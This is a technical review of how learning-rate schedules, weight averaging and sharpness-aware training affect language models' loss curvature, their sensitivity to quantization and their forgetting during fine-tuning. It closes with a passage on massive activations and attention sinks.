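Take a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(20x^2 + y^2)$$

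The minimum is at zero, the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, and the sharpness is 20. Moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, while moving y by the same amount raises it by 0.005. A move of length 0.1 along the diagonal changes each weight by about 0.071 and raises the loss by 0.0525, which is also the average over all directions.

Rounding a real model disturbs billions of weights at once, so the average direction matters more than the steepest one. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected rise in loss is

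$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where the trace Tr(H) is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For plain rounding with step s, the variance is s²/12, so the expected loss increase is s²Tr(H)/24. GPTQ chooses errors that partly cancel in each layer's output, so it should do better than this average. Still, the trace is probably a better guide to quantization damage than the sharpness.

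The approximation holds only for small changes, and 3-bit rounding may not be small enough. Curvature also depends on the scale of the weights. If normalization keeps a network's predictions the same when all its weights are halved, then halving them quadruples the curvature, because a change of fixed size is now twice as large relative to the weights. But the rounding errors also halve, so quantization does the same damage as before. A rise in curvature therefore predicts more damage only if the weights haven't shrunk to match.

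### How the learning rate can limit sharpness

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient from the weights. In the two-weight example, the slope along x is 20x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 20η. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so x still changes sign but grows. The limit is η = 0.1, which is 2 divided by the sharpness. More generally, gradient descent at learning rate η is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

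Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained mostly small image classifiers and computed each gradient on the whole training set. Sharpness rose until it reached this limit, 2/η, and then hovered there or slightly above, a regime they call the edge of stability. Training didn't diverge, because a network's loss is not exactly quadratic, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. They don't know why sharpness rises. In one network, trained with steps so small that sharpness never reached the limit, it rose from 6.3 to over 2,200.

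They also trained a network at a learning rate of η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off around 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately started rising and stopped only at the new limit of 300. If language models behaved the same way, a tenfold drop in the learning rate would raise the limit on sharpness tenfold.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, say there is no definitive proof that language-model training settles at a fixed sharpness, and they give three reasons. Developers compute each gradient on a small batch of text, usually show the model each text only once, and use Adam or a variant of it. With small batches, even plain gradient descent doesn't settle at a fixed sharpness.

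Adam complicates matters most. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the limit then applies to the Hessian after a corresponding rescaling, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of those averages. The largest eigenvalue of this rescaled matrix settles near

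$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, this is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising in the meantime. When training becomes unstable, the gradients grow, Adam shortens its steps in response, and the weights can move on into steeper regions. Rounding damage depends on the ordinary Hessian, so for Adam the theory puts a limit on a different quantity from the one that matters here.

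*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models. It describes a transformer of about 100 million parameters trained with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The model's rescaled sharpness stayed at its limit while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. Weight decay also lowers the limit, but only negligibly at ordinary settings.

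For larger models, Kalra and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, based on the smallest learning rate at which the next step raises the loss. By this measure, the curvature of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. But the learning rate was falling throughout that rise, so the effect of the decay can't be separated from that of more tokens. They also had to use batches a sixtieth of the original size and reconstruct Adam's running averages, which the developers hadn't published.

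### Quantization loss over the course of real training runs

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, using blocks of 128 weights. They report the quantization loss as a fraction of the model's own loss:

$$\frac{L(\text{quantized})}{L(\text{original})} - 1$$

This fraction rises slightly as the original loss falls, even if rounding always adds the same amount to the loss. For example, if the original loss fell from 2.5 to 2.3, an increase of 0.05 would go from 2.0% to 2.2% of it. This change is too small to affect the main result.

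The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Its developers held the learning rate at 0.0002 for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it over roughly another trillion. Quantization loss increased quickly at the beginning of training, stayed roughly flat for most of the constant-rate phase, and jumped during the decay. The unquantized model's loss did the reverse, dropping sharply during the decay. Accuracy on 12 standard benchmarks showed a similar but noisier pattern.

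The 2024 formulas don't fit this curve. Ouyang and colleagues' formula, fitted to the Pythia checkpoints, predicts that quantization loss grows by a factor of 3.3 between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, and by only 5% over the next trillion. In SmolLM3, quantization damage increased far more over the last trillion tokens than over the previous nine trillion.

The OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, had a different schedule. Their learning rate fell slowly along a cosine curve for 4 to 6 trillion tokens, then steeply in a short final phase. Quantization loss rose gradually in the first phase and sharply in the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second phase added 50 billion tokens to 4 trillion. By the Pythia formula, those extra tokens should raise the quantization loss by less than 1%.

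The jump could be partly due to a change in the training text. In the final phase, OLMo 2's developers switched to a mixture with more mathematics, academic papers and instructions, and only about half of it came from the original web text. The published runs can't show whether the new text contributed, because each developer changed several things at once.

OpenSci, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed the same pattern as SmolLM3. Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a brief loss spike partway through training. The loss recovered, but the damage from 4-bit rounding increased sharply, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues couldn't find the cause. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, had large and erratic quantization losses from the start, possibly because of numerical problems. In both Amber and Apertus, quantization loss still increased as the learning rate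 fell.

Training after the main run could raise or lower the quantization loss. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts lowered it, and later training on reasoning raised it substantially. Fine-tuning on instructions and on preferences between answers then lowered it again. All of these phases add tokens, so a formula based only on token count, model size and number of bits would predict an increase each time.

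### Controlled runs at different token budgets

To hold the training text constant, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer, built like Pythia 160M, on filtered educational web pages. They kept the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens. At 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, they branched off separate runs in which the learning rate decayed to zero, called cooldowns. The finished models therefore differed only in how much training came before the decay.

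Quantization loss rose sharply during every cooldown and ended at a similar level each time. According to the 2024 formulas, the model trained on 100 billion tokens should have had about three times the quantization loss of the one trained on 12 billion. Other quantization methods gave similar trends.

They also reran Kumar and colleagues' comparison with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With a cosine schedule, they reproduced the 2024 result that quantization loss grows noticeably with the token budget. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the larger one. That schedule could also give a lower loss before quantization, so the smaller damage wasn't simply the result of worse training.

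The cosine result needs explaining because all of those models had finished their decay too. The damage may depend on how long a model trains at a low learning rate. A cosine schedule that ends at zero spends the last fifth of the run below a tenth of its peak, which is about 2.5 billion tokens in a 12-billion-token run and 20 billion in a 100-billion-token run. A linear decay over the last tenth of a run is below a tenth of its peak for only the last hundredth of the run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suspect that the very small learning rates at the end of a cosine schedule do harm, but they didn't test this separately. If they are right, extra tokens do most of their damage when the model trains on them at a low learning rate.

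A cosine schedule isn't always worse than a warmup-stable-decay schedule, though. In another comparison, a cosine run with a much higher peak learning rate had both lower loss and lower quantization loss.

The table gives the ratio of tokens to parameters (D/N) for the main runs.

| Runs | Parameters | Training tokens | D/N | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11T | 3,700 | No |
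| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | 4T | 4,000 | No |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 4T | 570 | No |
| OpenSci | 1.3B | 1T | 770 | No |
| Cooldowns at six token budgets | 160M | 12B to 100B | 75 to 625 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 7B design, four learning rates | 7B | 300B | 43 | Yes |

The controlled cooldowns reached a D/N of 625, about a third of Llama 3 8B's. The 70-million-parameter models in the rerun may have gone further, but they trained on at most 100 billion tokens, which limits their D/N to about 1,400.

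These results suggest that token count has a much smaller effect than the 2024 formulas predict, but they don't rule out an effect. The 70-million-parameter model still got worse with more tokens under the new schedule. In the 160-million-parameter model, quantization loss rose slowly even while the learning rate was constant. The rapid increase at the beginning of SmolLM3's training also came long before any learning-rate decay.

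SmolLM3's plateau shows only that the weights before decay didn't become much more sensitive to rounding, up to a D/N of about 3,300. Its developers decayed the learning rate only once, at the end, so nobody knows whether a decay after 1 trillion tokens would have done less damage than the one after 10 trillion. The small models suggest that the timing would have made little difference, but they are a twentieth of SmolLM3's size and much less heavily trained.

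Learning-rate decay accounts well for the difference in quantization damage between a mid-run checkpoint and a finished model. It is a weaker explanation for differences between two finished models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, because both had been through a decay.

### Measurements of curvature

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also measured the curvature of their 160-million-parameter model directly, using 100 passages it hadn't trained on. The Hessian of a model this size is far too large to store, but a program can multiply it by a chosen vector without computing the whole matrix. Repeating this with random vectors gives an estimate of the trace, and repeatedly multiplying one vector by the Hessian gives the largest eigenvalue.

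The trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply in every cooldown, much like the quantization loss. Sharpness also surged in the cooldowns, but it had already risen once early in the constant phase. Only the largest eigenvalue increased in that early rise, while all of the 25 largest increased in the cooldowns. Since rounding pushes the weights in many directions at once, the broader increase in the cooldowns should matter more.

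Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. Unlike rounding, this disturbs the weights of early and late checkpoints by the same amount. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, the effect of the noise was steady while the learning rate was constant and increased dramatically once the learning rate fell. They describe the evidence that decay causes the increase as convincing but correlational.

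Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter model at four peak learning rates and plotted the loss around each finished set of weights. Quantization moved the weights further in the models with higher learning rates but raised their loss less, because the surrounding loss was flatter. Larger rounding errors therefore don't explain the greater damage in this comparison. All four models had the same token budget, so the comparison doesn't show that curvature also explains differences between token budgets.

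The size of the gradients doesn't seem to cause the quantization damage, although gradients tend to grow towards the end of training, at about the same time as the damage appears. AdamC, a variant of AdamW, reduces this growth and also changes the overall size of the weights, but quantization loss was almost identical with the two optimizers.

The best evidence that curvature matters comes from an experiment that changed it deliberately. Watts and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on a final 50 billion tokens with a method that favours flatter regions of the loss landscape. Its benchmark scores then fell 40% less under 4-bit quantization than those of a normally trained version.

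Curvature at the trained weights doesn't show what happens inside the network. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with randomly initialized ones whose weights have nearly the same rounding error. In the trained models, the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error arriving from earlier layers, so the total grows slowly. Pretraining therefore gives a model some protection against rounding. Learning-rate decay might weaken this cancellation, but that is only a guess.

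### Peak learning rate and weight decay

One way to reduce quantization damage is to train with a higher peak learning rate. In the 160-million-parameter runs, a higher peak consistently gave a lower quantization loss. Peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 led to about the same 16-bit loss before quantization, but the model trained with the higher peak did better at both 4 and 3 bits.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 design, on 250 billion tokens at four learning rates, then lowered each rate over another 50 billion. Higher rates again led to less quantization damage, although the damage was smaller overall. At 43 tokens per parameter, these models were barely past the compute-optimal ratio, so the experiment supports the effect in large models but doesn't test it in heavily trained ones.

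In the small models, the peak learning rate still mattered when every run ended at a learning rate of zero. The final rate therefore can't explain the differences. Neither can the 2/η limit on sharpness at the end of training, since it goes to infinity as η goes to zero. A low learning rate allows sharpness to rise, but how far it rises seems to depend on the rest of the run.

Among models with similar loss before quantization, those trained with stronger weight decay also degraded less when quantized to 3 and 4 bits, though the effect was smaller than that of the learning rate. Comparisons between two published models can therefore be misleading if their developers used different weight decay.

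### Averaging weights instead of lowering the learning rate

At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around a good solution, and lowering the rate lets them settle into it. Averaging several recent checkpoints removes some of the bouncing without lowering the rate. The simplest version, latest weight averaging (LAWA), takes the plain average of the last few checkpoints.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints, taken 500 steps apart, from the 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate. Before quantization, the averaged model was better than the individual checkpoints but worse than the models that had gone through a cooldown. After 3-bit quantization, it had a lower loss than all of them. In their curvature measurements, averaging led to a flatter region than decay did, which may explain the result.

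Averaging also reduced quantization loss in published models. For the three larger OLMo 2 models, the developers ran the final phase several times on different data and averaged the resulting checkpoints. The average had a lower quantization loss than any individual run. The released version of SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and had a lower quantization loss than either. These models had already been through learning-rate decay, so averaging can be useful after decay as well as in place of it.

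The best way to average depends on how coarse the rounding will be. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, describe this as a trade-off between lag and noise. Older checkpoints hold the average back, because they have had less training, but including more of them cancels more of the random movement. If the checkpoint saved d intervals ago has weight w_d, the two quantities are

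$$\text{lag} = \sum_d d\,w_d,\qquad \text{noise} = \sum_d w_d^2$$

Lag is the average age of the checkpoints. Noise is the fraction of the random variance that remains, assuming the movements in different checkpoints are independent. For ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart, the options compare as follows.

| Method | Lag in steps | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 1 |
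| Weights that fall linearly with age | 1,500 | 0.13 |
| Plain average (LAWA) | 2,250 | 0.10 |

In a model with 125 million parameters, the linearly weighted average did better at 4 bits and the plain average did better at 2 bits. Wang and colleagues derive this reversal from a simplified model of GPTQ. Removing noise matters more when rounding is coarser, while at 4 bits it is better to keep more of the recent progress.

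They also derived a family of weightings that gives the least noise for any chosen lag, and tested it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The averaged model's mean perplexity across 4, 3 and 2 bits was lower than that of models trained with either of two decay schedules, and the biggest gain was at 2 bits. Nobody has published such a comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens, where the choice between averaging and decay would matter most in practice.

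## Why heavily trained weights forget more when fine-tuned

Fine-tuning, like rounding, changes a finished model's weights. A base model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it on example conversations to make it an assistant. This instruction tuning can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that models forget more after longer pretraining, the original training on general text. They call it catastrophic overtraining when the forgetting outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining, leaving the fine-tuned model worse than if pretraining had stopped earlier.

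### Instruction tuning at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

The main example is OLMo-1B, the predecessor of OLMo 2 1B. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six published checkpoints, trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 conversations with an assistant. They tried seven learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the best one. They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which a stronger model (Llama 3 70B Instruct) judges each response against one from a reference model.

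Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. It was roughly as good as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the finished assistant. When Springer and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, its score on image tasks kept improving with more pretraining, but its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell.

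The evidence for a turning point is weak. There was no checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, so the decline depends on the last checkpoint of a single training run. That checkpoint also had the lowest learning rate, a problem Springer and colleagues point out.

OLMo 2 7B showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2,500. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. Llama 3 8B, at 1,900 tokens per parameter, is a little below the point where OLMo-1B's decline began if the ratio is what matters, but far past it if the total number of tokens matters. We can't tell from this comparison which one matters, partly because the 7B checkpoints all came from the first phase of training, before the steep final decay of the learning rate, and that alone might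 have protected them.

### Noise and fine-tuning in small models

To remove the learning rate as a confound, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters excluding embeddings. They trained a separate model for each of six budgets between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and every run used a cosine schedule that ended at zero. The ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from about 44 to about 8,500.

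Springer and colleagues first added random Gaussian noise to the finished weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the spread of that layer's weights before training, and used the same amount at every token budget. A given amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models trained on more tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. At a fixed noise level, perplexity after the noise fell at first with more pretraining and then rose. The rise began at a lower token budget when the noise was stronger.

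Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, so the learning rate roughly controlled the size of the change. Across ten datasets, including mathematics, code and film reviews, fine-tuning worsened web-text perplexity more as the pretraining token budget grew. At high learning rates, performance on the fine-tuning task also got worse beyond some pretraining budget.

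Developers normally choose the learning rate that works best for each model, and a smaller one can compensate for fragile weights if the model still learns the new task. This sometimes worked in the 30-million-parameter models. Springer and colleagues plotted six of the datasets after choosing the best learning rate for each. As pretraining got longer, web-text perplexity eventually got worse on four of them, and performance on the new task got worse on two. Whether catastrophic overtraining occurs therefore depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer.

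These runs show that the effect doesn't depend on comparing an unfinished schedule with a finished one, but their schedules still differ. All of them used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a warmup lasting a tenth of the run, so the shortest run trained on about 0.7 billion tokens at less than a tenth of the peak rate, and the longest on about 24 billion.

Weight decay also acted for much longer in the longer runs. If the batches contained 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, weight decay alone would have shrunk a starting weight to about 80% of its value in the shortest run and to below 0.1% in the longest. Gradient updates work against this shrinkage, so the weights may have ended up larger or smaller overall. Noise scaled to the initial weights may therefore have been larger relative to the final weights at some token budgets than at others. This objection applies less to the fine-tuning results,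 which don't rely on artificial noise.

### A model that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough to solve by hand. It learns to reproduce a fixed linear map y = Ax, where x and y are lists of d numbers. The network multiplies x by two weight matrices in turn, W₁ and W₂, whose product must equal A. A splits into d independent directions, each with a strength σ (its singular value), and these directions play the role of features.

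The network learns strong features first. For each feature, it must grow the product of two weights, ab, from near zero to σ, the feature's strength. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both weights grow roughly as exp(2σt), where t is the training time. A feature twice as strong therefore takes about half as long to learn. Once the network has learned n features, its loss is the sum of σ² over the features it hasn't learned.

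Now add noise with variance γ² to every weight. A learned feature has a = b = √σ, so an error e in one of the two weights changes their product by e√σ and adds σe² to the squared error. Noise in the other entries of the two matrices interacts with the feature in the same way, which brings the total to 2dγ²σ. A feature with weights of zero adds no such penalty. The expected loss after noise is

$$\tilde{L}(n) = \sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i + \text{constant}$$

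Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss after noise but adds 2dγ²σ, so it lowers that loss only when σ is above 2dγ². Since the network learns its features from strongest to weakest, the loss after noise falls until the next feature is weaker than this threshold, then rises as training continues.

The numbers in the table are invented. The five features have strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The noise puts the threshold at 2.5, except in the last column, where weaker noise puts it at 0.5. The constant is left out.

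| Features learned | Base loss | Penalty from noise | Loss after noise | Loss after weaker noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 30 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

The base loss falls with each row of the table. After noise is added, the network does best with three features, because the fourth has a strength of only 2. With the weaker noise, every feature is worth learning, and the U-shape disappears.

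Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. Suppose the new task uses the same feature directions as pretraining but requires different strengths. If both of a feature's weights are zero, their gradients are zero too, so fine-tuning can change only the features that pretraining has already built. Changing a feature's strength from σ_pre to σ_ft adds (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the pretraining loss, so fine-tuning can do more damage to a network that has learned more features. For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 in pretraining and the new task requires strength 3. A network that never learns the feature has a pretraining loss of 1 from it, while a network that learns it and then fine-tunes it to 3 has a loss of 4. A penalty of strength λ on moving away from the pretrained solution divides the added loss by (1+λ)², but leaves the new task only partly learned.

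The learning rate plays no role in this argument, so sensitivity can in principle grow with training alone. The proof that fine-tuning eventually makes the network worse relies on a stronger assumption, that the new task requires the weak, late features at several times their pretraining strength. It is also unclear how closely a transformer resembles this network. The argument gives a more precise version of the earlier suggestion that longer training packs more into the weights, but it doesn't show that this happens in language models.

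### Forgetting and the end of the schedule

Rofin and colleagues investigated the learning rate as a possible cause. In their noise tests, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B had become sharper only once the learning rate fell. In Pythia 14M, which is small enough for them to compute the largest Hessian eigenvalue directly, that eigenvalue rose and fell with their noise-based measure of sharpness.

One study fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps at the same learning rate and measured the drop in accuracy on six general tests. In SmolLM3, forgetting increased suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

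Its internal representations followed the same course. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, Rofin and colleagues collected residual-stream vectors from both versions and found the k directions along which each set varied most. They then averaged the angles between the two sets of directions:

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{base}Q_{FT}^{\top}\right)$$

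The rows of each matrix Q are the k directions, and σ_i is the i-th singular value of the product. This mean principal angle (MPA) is zero if fine-tuning leaves the main directions unchanged and 90 degrees if it replaces them with perpendicular ones. For SmolLM3, the angle was about the same at every checkpoint from the constant phase and rose sharply during the decay in all four plotted layers. In Gemma 3 1B, the angle also agreed closely with a measure based on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into separate features.

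Rofin and colleagues' study of single fine-tuning steps in OLMo-1B helps explain why steeper curvature makes the representations rotate further. As they moved the weights along a step, the angle of rotation grew in proportion to the distance, but the fine-tuning loss fell more and more slowly. Large steps therefore cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss. In an invented example, a short step lowers the loss by 0.07 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.10 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Reducing the loss by 0.70 then takes ten short steps and 10 degrees of rotation, or seven long steps and 14 degrees.

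Rofin and colleagues found that a later, sharper checkpoint behaved as if the learning rate were higher, with steps that overshot more and caused more rotation. This fits another of their results, that in four models with about 1 billion parameters each, a higher fine-tuning learning rate led to more forgetting even at the same fine-tuning loss.

Rofin and colleagues also tested directly whether learning-rate decay causes the rise in sharpness, but the test did not show that it does. Starting from a SmolLM3 checkpoint late in the constant phase, they trained for another 2,000 steps, about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the learning rate constant and the other lowered it to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, since the original decay lasted for roughly a trillion tokens, or that the switch to a different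 training text affected the result. Both explanations are plausible, but the result leaves their causal claim weaker than the SmolLM3 curves suggest.

Curvature at the starting point may not fully determine how much a model forgets. In tests on small models, Springer and colleagues found that large weight changes raised the loss far more than the local curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code and found that the curvature estimate was usually too high, especially after long pretraining. Both groups found that the estimate works well for small changes, but it may be wrong in either direction for the larger changes that fine-tuning can make.

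### Pretraining towards flatter weights

If steep curvature causes forgetting, then a model that pretraining leaves in a flatter region should forget less. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAM starts each update with a small step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Computing two gradients per update roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

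Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, using either AdamW alone or SAM, and fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. They compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, so a model couldn't appear to forget less just because it had learned less of the new task. For the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The gap widened as the token budget grew from 12 billion (200 tokens per parameter) to 192 billion (3,200 per parameter).

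SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same base loss. They matched the loss because SAM usually gave a slightly worse base model, so its benefit could have come from training more slowly, which would act like stopping early. On three of the five datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their base loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

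The learning-rate schedule also affected forgetting. In models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, a higher peak rate reduced forgetting, even when the peak was high enough to harm the base model. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, decaying over the last 20% of training produced the best base model, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old abilities.

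Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and left out the decay. Their 1- and 8-billion-parameter models trained without decay were consistently better after fine-tuning, even where the decayed versions had been better beforehand. This also held for overtrained models. The models without decay were in flatter regions of the loss.

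Using SAM only during the decay gives much of its benefit for about a tenth more compute. Watts and colleagues trained the flatter version of OLMo 2 1B described earlier this way. Before fine-tuning, the standard version scored 43.2 on a set of ten benchmarks and the SAM version scored 42.9. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark score than the standard version did. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less on Tülu 3, a set of instructions. SAM didn't reduce forgetting on MusicPile, a collection of texts about music.

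Most of the SAM model's 40% advantage under 4-bit quantization came from one benchmark, GSM8K, where quantization cut the standard model's score from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model's from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks combined, SAM reduced the drop in scores by about 17%, with both models' drops measured from the standard model's original scores.

### Tokens, schedule or capacity

There are three possible explanations for this fragility. The first is that training on more text is enough to make the weights fragile, as in the linear network. The second is that the low learning rates near the end of training let the weights settle in steeper regions of the loss. The third is that a model's parameters can store a limited amount, so once pretraining has filled them, the model can fit new data only by losing old knowledge.

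These explanations are hard to separate because a longer run usually brings more tokens, more steps at a low learning rate and fuller weights together. But only the capacity explanation implies that no fine-tuning method should let a full model keep its old abilities while learning new ones. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) provides a test by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with a gradual transition from the pretraining objective to the new one. As the pretraining budget grew, performance fell with ordinary fine-tuning but held steady or improved with the gradual transition, and the best result on an instruction dataset came from the most heavily trained checkpoint. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped.

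| Experiment | What differed between the models | What the design can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B checkpoints | Tokens and learning rate | None of the three |
| Springer and colleagues, small models | Tokens and time at low learning rates | Only excludes an unfinished decay as the cause |
| Rofin and colleagues, SmolLM3 at a constant rate | Tokens | Tokens from schedule |
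| Rofin and colleagues, SmolLM3 during decay | Learning rate, tokens and training text | None of the three by itself |
| Watts and colleagues, length of decay | Schedule | Schedule from tokens |
| Watts and colleagues, SAM at equal base loss | Optimizer | Capacity from curvature |
| Yano and colleagues | Whether the learning rate decays | Schedule from tokens |
| *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* | Method of fine-tuning | Capacity from the other two |

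Exhausted capacity is the weakest of the three as a full explanation. The loss-smoothing result suggests that the most heavily trained checkpoint still had room for the new task. The SAM models had the same number of parameters and the same base loss as the AdamW models but forgot less, which is hard to explain if forgetting depends only on how much capacity is used. Capacity could still contribute. Decay lowers the base loss sharply, so the jump in forgetting in SmolLM3 might partly reflect extra information stored at that point. None of these studies measured how many bits per parameter a model stores, and two models with equal loss might store different amounts.

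The learning-rate schedule is the best-supported explanation, because Watts and colleagues and Yano and colleagues changed it deliberately and saw forgetting or performance after fine-tuning change with it. The curves from SmolLM3, which was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, are consistent with this. The schedule also explains why Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw quantization damage jump at the same point in SmolLM3's training.

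It remains unclear how much training on more tokens increases forgetting when the learning-rate schedule is the same. As with quantization, SmolLM3's long plateau can't show whether extra tokens make a model more vulnerable to a later learning-rate decay. In the 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues, damage from 4-bit quantization under AdamW was greatest at the largest token budgets, even with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. But the peak learning rate also fell, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, because Watts and colleagues chose the peak that gave the lowest base loss. Their results show that a lower peak makes a model more fragile.

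A cleaner test would train one model at a constant learning rate, run decays of equal length from checkpoints at several token counts, and fine-tune each resulting model. The cooldown runs of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues already provide such models, and their quantization damage stayed level as the token count grew. Fine-tuning those models, and larger ones trained on a few thousand tokens per parameter, would show whether forgetting also stays level.

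## How massive activations arise and produce attention sinks

Long training could also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The most conspicuous are a few enormous values in the residual stream, called massive activations. The tokens that carry them usually also receive a large share of the attention, which makes those tokens attention sinks. However, experiments can remove either the massive activations or the attention sinks and leave the other largely in place.

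### Measuring spikes and sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest value in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values stood out like this. They were always in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The paper loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the layer's output.

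Massive activations hardly depend on the text, and the model evidently relies on them as constants. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%.

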